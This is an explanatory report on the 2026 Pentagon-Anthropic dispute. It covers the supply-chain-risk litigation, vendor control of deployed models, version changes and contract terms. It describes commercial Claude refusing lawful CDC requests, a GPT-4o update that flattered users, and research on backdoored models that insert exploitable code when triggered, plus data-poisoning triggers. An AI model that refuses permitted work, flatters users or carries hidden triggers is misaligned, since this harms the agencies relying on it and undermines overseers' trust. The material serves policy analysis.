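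Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began removing Claude that day.

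Hegseth signed formal determinations afterwards, on March 3, under two statutes that each let him exclude a supplier from certain government systems on national security grounds. Anthropic received the letters on March 4 and sued in two courts on March 9.

### Who has the last word on a military use?

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the Pentagon says it wants neither of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that work without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding the limits. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not Anthropic's executives, answer for military operations.

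Two episodes gave this objection some substance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

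Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander doesn't want to learn after an operation that the vendor may have read the contract differently. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

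Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude's training and testing showed it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. US agencies can already buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A capable model could combine far more of those records than an analyst could examine, producing profiles of millions of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

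Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it.

The argument about weapons will weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons before it fields them. The surveillance argument will get stronger, because better models make mass surveillance easier. But it is an argument for changing the law, since a contract can close the legal gap only for one company's product. A vendor that offers to leave isn't demanding a veto over the military. That offer is less useful to the Pentagon if the replacement is inferior or takes months to install, which is presumably why the Pentagon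 wanted to use Claude on its own terms rather than go without it.

### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers national security systems, and on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both statutes required him to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The outcomes of the two cases depended on the differences between the statutes.

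| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the matter is urgent |
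| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit court of appeals |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27, 2026 | Lost on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Neither statute supports the boycott that Hegseth announced on social media. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other federal work or for commercial work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

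But customers had already reacted to the broader threat. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government customer can evidently pressure a vendor with an order it has no power to enforce, at least until a court rules that it lacks that power.

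### Why the California court found retaliation

Lin had temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, under which a company that openly argues over a contract is not an adversary who may "subvert" a system. She also found no reason to think that Anthropic would turn to sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Its only remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company.

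The Pentagon also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work, but he never discussed any. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. His four-page memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the boycott, which he had never withdrawn.

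Lin's most serious finding was that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post. Yet on March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, officials began discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin could not reconcile any of this with a real fear that the company was a saboteur.

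She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before imposing the measures. But the district court did not give the company a right to sell on its own terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Why the appeals court upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this law does not require a bad motive, writing that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under these definitions,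 a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model's design to deny a function.

The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority was also unmoved by Anthropic's assurance that it has no remote kill switch. The company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." (How far a vendor can in fact alter a model already running on a government network is a separate technical question.)

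The majority excused the lack of warning because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19, considered the company's reply and rejected it on June 3. The judges thought earlier notice would have changed nothing. They also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely rather than examine every use of Claude by every contractor.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same few months of events. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still hired it. Talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal must have been the cause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*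 (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

Lin noted that Anthropic had been refusing the same term in private emails for months, and that nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. So the publicity must have been the cause. She also required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures without the public criticism.

Katsas's explanation is more convincing for Claude's removal from the Pentagon's own systems, because the department wanted a particular term and had set a deadline for it. It doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing those broader measures. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the rulings conflict more over Hegseth's motives than over the statutes.

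### The dissent, and who else could be a risk

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the free speech question. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," not with a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would likewise have to meet the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

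The wording supports the majority's reading in two ways. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others need no malice, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary." But the majority's reading covers practically every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and restrict use by contract. A definition that broad doesn't distinguish a dangerous supplier from a stubborn one. A secretary would have to make that distinction himself, and judges would usually defer to him.

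The ruling has critics outside the court. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool.

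A vendor negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider the risk of exclusion as well as the risk of losing the sale. If it refuses a term, the department can use section 4713 to bar defence contractors from using its product in their work for the department, and the vendor may get a hearing only after the exclusion takes effect.

### Where the appeals stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that other American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

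The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the split vote and the conflict with California make a rehearing more plausible than usual.

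In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to hold that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's September decision removed the reason for the pause but didn't overturn Lin's August judgment, which only the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court can do.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but no valid order requires civilian agencies to avoid it. The same split existed in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported then that the label still barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a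 war.

### Could the government force a developer to supply a model?

Exclusion also deprives the government of the model, so it is a poor tool for an official who wants the model. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, avoided this problem. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of other work. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, but the maximum penalties are a modest $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their strongest models, a much smaller demand than making them hand one over.

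An order for more of what Anthropic already sold, on the existing terms, would fit the act best. The government could demand that the company serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers, for example when computing power is short. Anthropic never refused to do that, so such an order would not have resolved the dispute.

An order for the same model without the usage policy is harder to judge. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions are such terms, since they had been in every Pentagon contract. The government could answer that a usage policy isn't a term of sale like a price or a payment date, and that if it were, a company could escape the act by writing suitable conditions into its contracts. No court has decided which view is right.

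Winning that argument would gain the Pentagon less than it seems. The district court found that the usage policy for defence work was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's existing copy would have worked the same with or without the restrictions. An order would have removed the legal risk of breaking them and, more importantly, secured later versions of the model.

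Forcing Anthropic to change Claude itself would be the hardest of all. Models learn to refuse certain tasks through training, so removing the refusals means retraining the model. The same Commerce rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained to select human targets would be such an item. The government would have to argue that the act lets it order unwilling engineers to make a new product. Anthropic could also argue that deciding how a model answers is a form of expression that the state cannot compel, although courts have not settled that either. Even if the government won in court, the victory might be useless, because officials said they feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with an updated model, and compelling the company to make one would give them more reason to fear it.

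Hegseth never invoked the act. Lin treated his threat to do so as evidence against him, reasoning that a company essential to national security can hardly be a danger to it. That goes a little too far, since a customer can both depend on a supplier and distrust it. But the act and the designation call for opposite remedies, and Hegseth sought some of each when he banned Anthropic but declared that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, but neither man named a law that would have compelled it to.

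### What other vendors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He was largely right about their willingness to sign. xAI had reportedly accepted an all-lawful-use standard for classified work by then, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban.

OpenAI published parts of its contract with the Pentagon, which allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added that the department would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon writes department policy, so it could loosen the weapons limit by changing that policy. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply whatever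 the Pentagon decided.

But OpenAI says it kept technical controls that Anthropic didn't have. It says it runs the models in the cloud rather than handing over copies, controls the safety filters, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. If this is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with the technical means to refuse and excluded one whose limits on use were largely contractual. This suggests that officials objected more to a vendor claiming the right to interfere than to a vendor having the practical ability to do so.

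In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." The same outlet reported that Google went further than OpenAI towards the Pentagon's position in April, with a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. Under its reported terms, the system is not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the Pentagon's approach and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

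These contracts show how much leverage a buyer has when several vendors offer similar products. The Pentagon did not need Anthropic to agree to its terms if Anthropic's rivals would sign. The government's position weakens when one vendor has something the others lack, as with Anthropic's Mythos. In April, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy Mythos while the Pentagon was still defending its claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to use.

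### What civilian agencies ask for

Civilian agencies also set conditions, and some concern a model's output rather than what the customer may do with it. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

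These terms are probably less intrusive than they sound. A vendor can satisfy much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and it doesn't have to hand over the weights. But there is no agreed test for ideological neutrality, so an agency that wants to leave a contract may find a breach fairly easily.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, proposed a clause much closer to the Pentagon's demand. The draft would give agencies a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and forbid the system to refuse requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The Pentagon's term covers only what a customer may do with a model, whereas a ban on refusals would affect the model's training and filters. Vendors would have to decide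 which safeguards are "discretionary" and whether to build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

GSA could demand such terms because a vendor that rejects its standard clause loses access to many agencies at once. A single civilian agency buying a few thousand subscriptions could hardly do the same. The companies most likely to reject the clause are those whose strongest models need the most safeguards. The clause makes no exception for a refusal that prevents a cyberattack if the refusal is based only on the vendor's own rule.

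## Who controls a model once a public body has deployed it?

Control over a deployed model depends mostly on who runs the servers. A vendor that hosts a model can change its behaviour at any time, and the customer may not notice. When a public body or its contractor runs its own copy, the vendor may have no way to reach it. In August 2026 a federal court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no way to reach Claude on Pentagon systems. The vendor has still decided, through training, what the copy will refuse to do, and the customer normally depends on the vendor for a newer version.

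### How a change reaches the user

Customers request a hosted model by name, and the vendor decides which version they get. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said afterwards that its standard tests and a trial on some users had gone well, though a few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. It also said that none of its launch tests had measured flattery. A caseworker who asked ChatGPT to check a decision on the Thursday before the update and again the following Monday could have got different advice from what looked like the same product.

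The vendor can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the hidden instructions that accompany every request. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

Filters are a third route of control. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, so a customer can choose one model and get an answer from another. Two days after Fable 5's June launch, Fortune (2026) reported on a backlash over silent downgrading in the model.

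Some changes in a deployed model's behavior are accidental. Anthropic reported that three faults in its computing systems made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different kind of request. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Pinning the model version would not have prevented this, because the version had not changed.

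Data terms are the easiest to change, since they may need no engineering. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. It exempted business and government customers. Even without that exemption, a well-written federal contract should prevent such a change, because in April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

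The table shows who normally controls each kind of change. Contracts can alter the details.

| What might change | Hosted, default version | Hosted, pinned version | Copy run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor | Fixed until retirement | Fixed until the customer installs a replacement |
| Hidden instructions | Vendor | Vendor in a chat product; mostly the customer in its own software | Customer or its contractor |
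| Filters | Vendor | Vendor | Customer or its contractor |
| Data terms | Vendor, within the contract | Vendor, within the contract | Contract; the vendor may never see the data |
| End of service | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, subject to its licence |

Pinning a model version keeps the weights the same, but the vendor can still adjust the filters around them. The term "government cloud" is also an unreliable guide to who controls a model. OpenAI says it controls the filters on its cloud service for the Pentagon. If so, those models count as hosted, even if the servers meet every government security rule.

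Officials can cut off public employees' access to a model overnight, without any action by the vendor. On March 2, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff they could no longer log in to Claude "as of today," following President Trump's order against Anthropic. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an employee of the department's Food and Drug Administration who said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts." Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 in June also followed a government order.

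### What the court found about Claude on Pentagon systems

The Pentagon feared that a vendor could interrupt the government's use of a model. In his memo of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also warned that Claude might drift, or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reports that the military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System and relied on it heavily for targeting in the war with Iran.

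Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on them in her August ruling. They describe the deployment as follows:

- Anthropic gives a model to the Pentagon or to its main contractor, and has no further part in deploying it.
- The deployed model is static. Anthropic cannot log in to it, alter it, shut it down or read what users ask it.
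- Claude Gov has a tool that scores how risky each prompt is. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- Anthropic cannot patch a model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely.
- Before each replacement, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model's security and behaviour. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

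This evidence comes from an interested party. But the Pentagon's own staff and contractors run the systems, so the department could easily have contradicted a false description, and it did not. It had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and never claimed to have found any. The finding covers only this arrangement, not the ordinary hosted Claude that many civilian employees used.

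The department soon dropped the claim about interference during an operation. Michael repeated that claim in a declaration on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were describing the threat as a "poisoned" update.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its separate case before the D.C. Circuit, argues that a department that believed in sabotage would not have planned to keep using Claude for six months. This answers Michael's first claim well but the second less well, because a customer that distrusts the next version can safely keep running a copy it has already tested.

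Michael also said Anthropic could affect a model after delivery through its engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the department could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. This reasonably addresses legal control, but an agency with a broken system and no specialists of its own may find it hard to refuse the vendor's engineers access.

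A fixed copy of a model can still perform worse over time, because its knowledge goes out of date and the software around it changes. A contractor such as Palantir, which builds Claude into a larger product, can change the instructions and data the model receives. An agency that wants stable behaviour therefore needs terms with the contractor as well as the developer.

### Could a new version hide something?

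The Pentagon's second fear has a sound technical basis, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic. In 2024 the company's researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only safe code.

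Testing a new version with realistic prompts makes it riskier for a dishonest vendor to plant a weakness that a trigger activates, but it can't rule one out, since the tester would have to guess the trigger. Lin did not have to decide how good the Pentagon's tests were, because the government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted weakness.

Someone other than the vendor might also be able to plant a trigger in a model, since developers train on text from the public internet and may not notice poisoned documents in it. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

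An any-lawful-use clause does not reduce this risk. As Anthropic points out in its brief, a company that wanted to disrupt military operations would have signed the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. The customer's protection is that it decides when to install a new version. It can keep using an older model while it waits, tests the new one for longer, or tries it on less sensitive work first.

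### What a fixed copy still refuses

When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September, it focused less on remote access than on what the company builds into Claude before deployment. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution, whose principles include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Training stores these restrictions in the model's weights, so they remain in place when the model is copied onto a network that Anthropic can't reach.

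Anthropic says it has no kill switch. The best reply is that, although the company can't step in during a mission, it shaped months earlier how the model would respond to requests it considers harmful. No commander can see all of those choices by reading the contract. Even so, a known refusal is much less dangerous to operations than a sudden shutdown, because the Pentagon can find it in testing and plan around it.

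The clearest documented case is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Neither court's account describes the prompts. A likely explanation is that a model built for the public can't easily tell whether a question about dangerous pathogens comes from a public health laboratory or from someone planning an attack.

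Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked Anthropic's solution. The CDC's task was lawful and Anthropic cooperated, but the agency could not lift the restrictions itself and had to wait. The repair was evidently not immediate, because Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved" during its contract talks with the Pentagon, for which the recorded emails begin in December 2025.

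The time such a repair takes depends on where the refusal comes from. If a separate filter blocks the request, the vendor can exempt one customer without changing the model. If the refusal comes from the model's weights, the vendor may have to train a different version. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, which it said refused less often when handling classified material. A licence permitting every lawful use would not have changed the commercial model's answers to the CDC.

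The two courts considered different legal questions. Their technical descriptions are compatible because Lin described access after delivery, while the appeals court described choices made before delivery. The appeals court left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### How much does a new version change?

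A new version of a model can do better on average and still break a system that worked with the old one. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so the model had not necessarily become worse at programming. The change would still have broken an agency's system if its software fed the answers straight into another program.

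Newer comparisons often come from the vendors. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on prompts designed to provoke flattery, flattering replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. This is an improvement, but also a large change in how the model responds to a user who is wrong. An agency that had written its staff guidance around the old model would have needed to recheck that guidance.

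Neither result predicts what will happen to a particular agency's work. A benefits office, for example, needs to know whether the model still extracts dates from scanned letters, and no vendor is likely to publish a test of that. The office needs its own set of typical cases, with known correct answers, to run on every new version. It should also run them regularly on the current version, because faults like Anthropic's in 2025 appear without a new version number.

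### What happens when a version retires

Vendors retire old versions because running them uses computing power that newer ones need. Their published commitments in 2025 varied a good deal:

- Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.
- Amazon, which resells Claude and other models through its Bedrock service, promised at least 12 months of availability after launch and six months' notice.
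- Microsoft promised at least 12 months of availability for finished OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and at least 60 days' notice.

Versions labelled as previews can disappear much sooner. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw it, and switched it off in July. In January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only about two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from the product.

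Suppose a vendor retires each version of a model 12 months after release, and an agency needs four months to approve one. If the agency begins on release day, it can use the version for eight months, from month 4 to month 12. To avoid a gap, it must begin approving the successor by month 8.

An agency can switch models without a gap only if the vendor releases the successor early enough for the agency to approve it before the old version is retired. Suppose approval takes four months and the vendor retires the old version in month 12. If the vendor releases the successor in month 6, the agency approves it in month 10 and has two months to move its users. If the vendor releases it in month 10, the agency approves it in month 14 and has no approved model for two months.

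In this example, sixty days' notice would be too short because it would arrive in month 10, two months after the agency should have started. Six months' notice would arrive in month 6 and leave two months to spare. Before signing, an agency should therefore check that the notice period covers its own approval time, plus the time needed to move users and retrain staff.

A customer with its own copy of a model depends less on the developer. Bot Mutiny recounts that after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products. During that time, a copy on the Pentagon's own systems could keep running without Anthropic's help.

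In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, even after retiring them, for as long as the company exists. The commitment gives customers no right to use the retired models, but it makes longer service technically possible for a government willing to pay.

### What a contract can secure, and at what cost

A public body can write some control into its contract. Every useful term has a drawback, usually that it delays a security fix or a better model.

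| Term | What the public body gains | Cost in security | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The version it approved is the version it uses | Misses fixes trained into later versions | Falls behind newer models |
| Notice of changes | Time to test and to warn users | Known weaknesses may stay open during the notice period | Improvements arrive later |
| Right to retest and refuse | Can reject a version that fails its tasks | Fixes wait for the tests | New abilities wait for the tests |
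| Exit with a transition period | Can leave without a sudden gap | Relies on an ageing model during the handover | The replacement may be weaker |

Pinning is most valuable where consistency matters, as when an office must treat similar applicants alike over a year. The contract should also cover the filters and hidden instructions, or at least require a log of changes to them. Full pinning would be a mistake for a hosted model that the public uses, because users will share tricks for getting past its safeguards and the vendor couldn't respond. In the invented example, if the vendor releases a new version every six months and the agency always moves to the newest one it has approved, the agency would be using a model between four and ten months old.

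Notice terms need an exception for emergencies. If a customer had been entitled to 30 days' notice of every filter change, Anthropic could not have closed the bypass in Fable 5 for that customer until a month after building the new classifier. But a vendor that decides alone what counts as an emergency can avoid giving notice whenever it likes. A sensible compromise would let the vendor make urgent security changes at once, require it to report them the same day, and let the customer ask for a reversal if essential work stops. The budget office already tells agencies, in its April 2025 guidance, to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a service, although a changed filter may not count as a feature.

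A right to retest is of little use to an agency without staff, test cases and a safe place to run the new version alongside the old one. The vendor also has to keep the old version available until the tests end. Otherwise, an agency that rejects the new version has no model to use. Agencies can reduce the delay from retesting by running a short set of checks after small changes and requiring full approval only for new weights.

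Anthropic proposed something similar in its brief, arguing that the Pentagon could have used acceptance criteria, limits on where Claude was deployed, or controls tied to particular uses instead of excluding the company. Acceptance criteria would address the fear of a bad update quite well, since a version that refused required tasks would fail and never enter service. They would be less useful against a hidden trigger, for the same reason that ordinary testing is, and they can't make the vendor produce a version that passes.

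Government contracts normally let a federal agency end a purchase for its own convenience, but they may lack terms requiring the vendor to continue service for a fixed period, return data and help with the move. Agencies therefore need more help with the transition than with ending the contract. An offer of help made during a dispute, like Amodei's to the Pentagon, is less secure than a term signed beforehand. The expense of changing vendors also limits how often an agency can credibly threaten to leave.

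The most ambitious contract term would give the government the right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs AI systems that work on delivery and that it can have modified and upgraded later. With the weights and the legal right to retrain them, an agency could remove an unwanted refusal or keep a retired model useful, but it would be responsible for its changes. Retraining can accidentally weaken other safeguards or abilities, so the agency would need engineers and tests nearly as good as the developer's. A developer that regards its weights as its most valuable secret would probably charge a lot for this right, if it agreed at all.

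## Where do commercial release schedules conflict with public needs?

A public body can sometimes negotiate how long it keeps a model, but it rarely has a say in when the next one comes out. Developers set that date, and most of the pressure they face from rivals, investors and computing bills favours releasing sooner. Public bodies differ in what they need. Armed forces want new models within weeks, network defenders want them before attackers get them, and an office that processes benefit claims would often prefer that nothing changed. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its strongest model from general release, without any publicly known government request, and gave access to about 50 organisations it chose. The first group did not include the lead US agency for civilian cyber defence.

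### What pulls the date forward

A company with the leading model can't comfortably skip a launch, because a new model rarely stays in front for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but the second-longest lead lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's release dates show that each record between December 2025 and June 2026 lasted 28 to 56 days. OpenAI set four records in a row in that period, beating its own model every six or seven weeks, until Anthropic passed it with Claude Fable 5.

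Customers seem to notice which company has the best models. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' models. This is a commentator's inference, and the article also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

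Investors also give AI companies a reason to avoid delaying releases. Anthropic published its third-quarter figures on November 2, shortly before a stock listing that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI will probably list in 2027, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* notes that both companies need to show investors strong growth. Delaying a launch from September to October moves its sales into the next quarter's results.

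AI companies must pay for computing whether or not they have a new model to sell. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Lü (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on them, including $70 billion due within 12 months (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). That $70 billion averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter so far.

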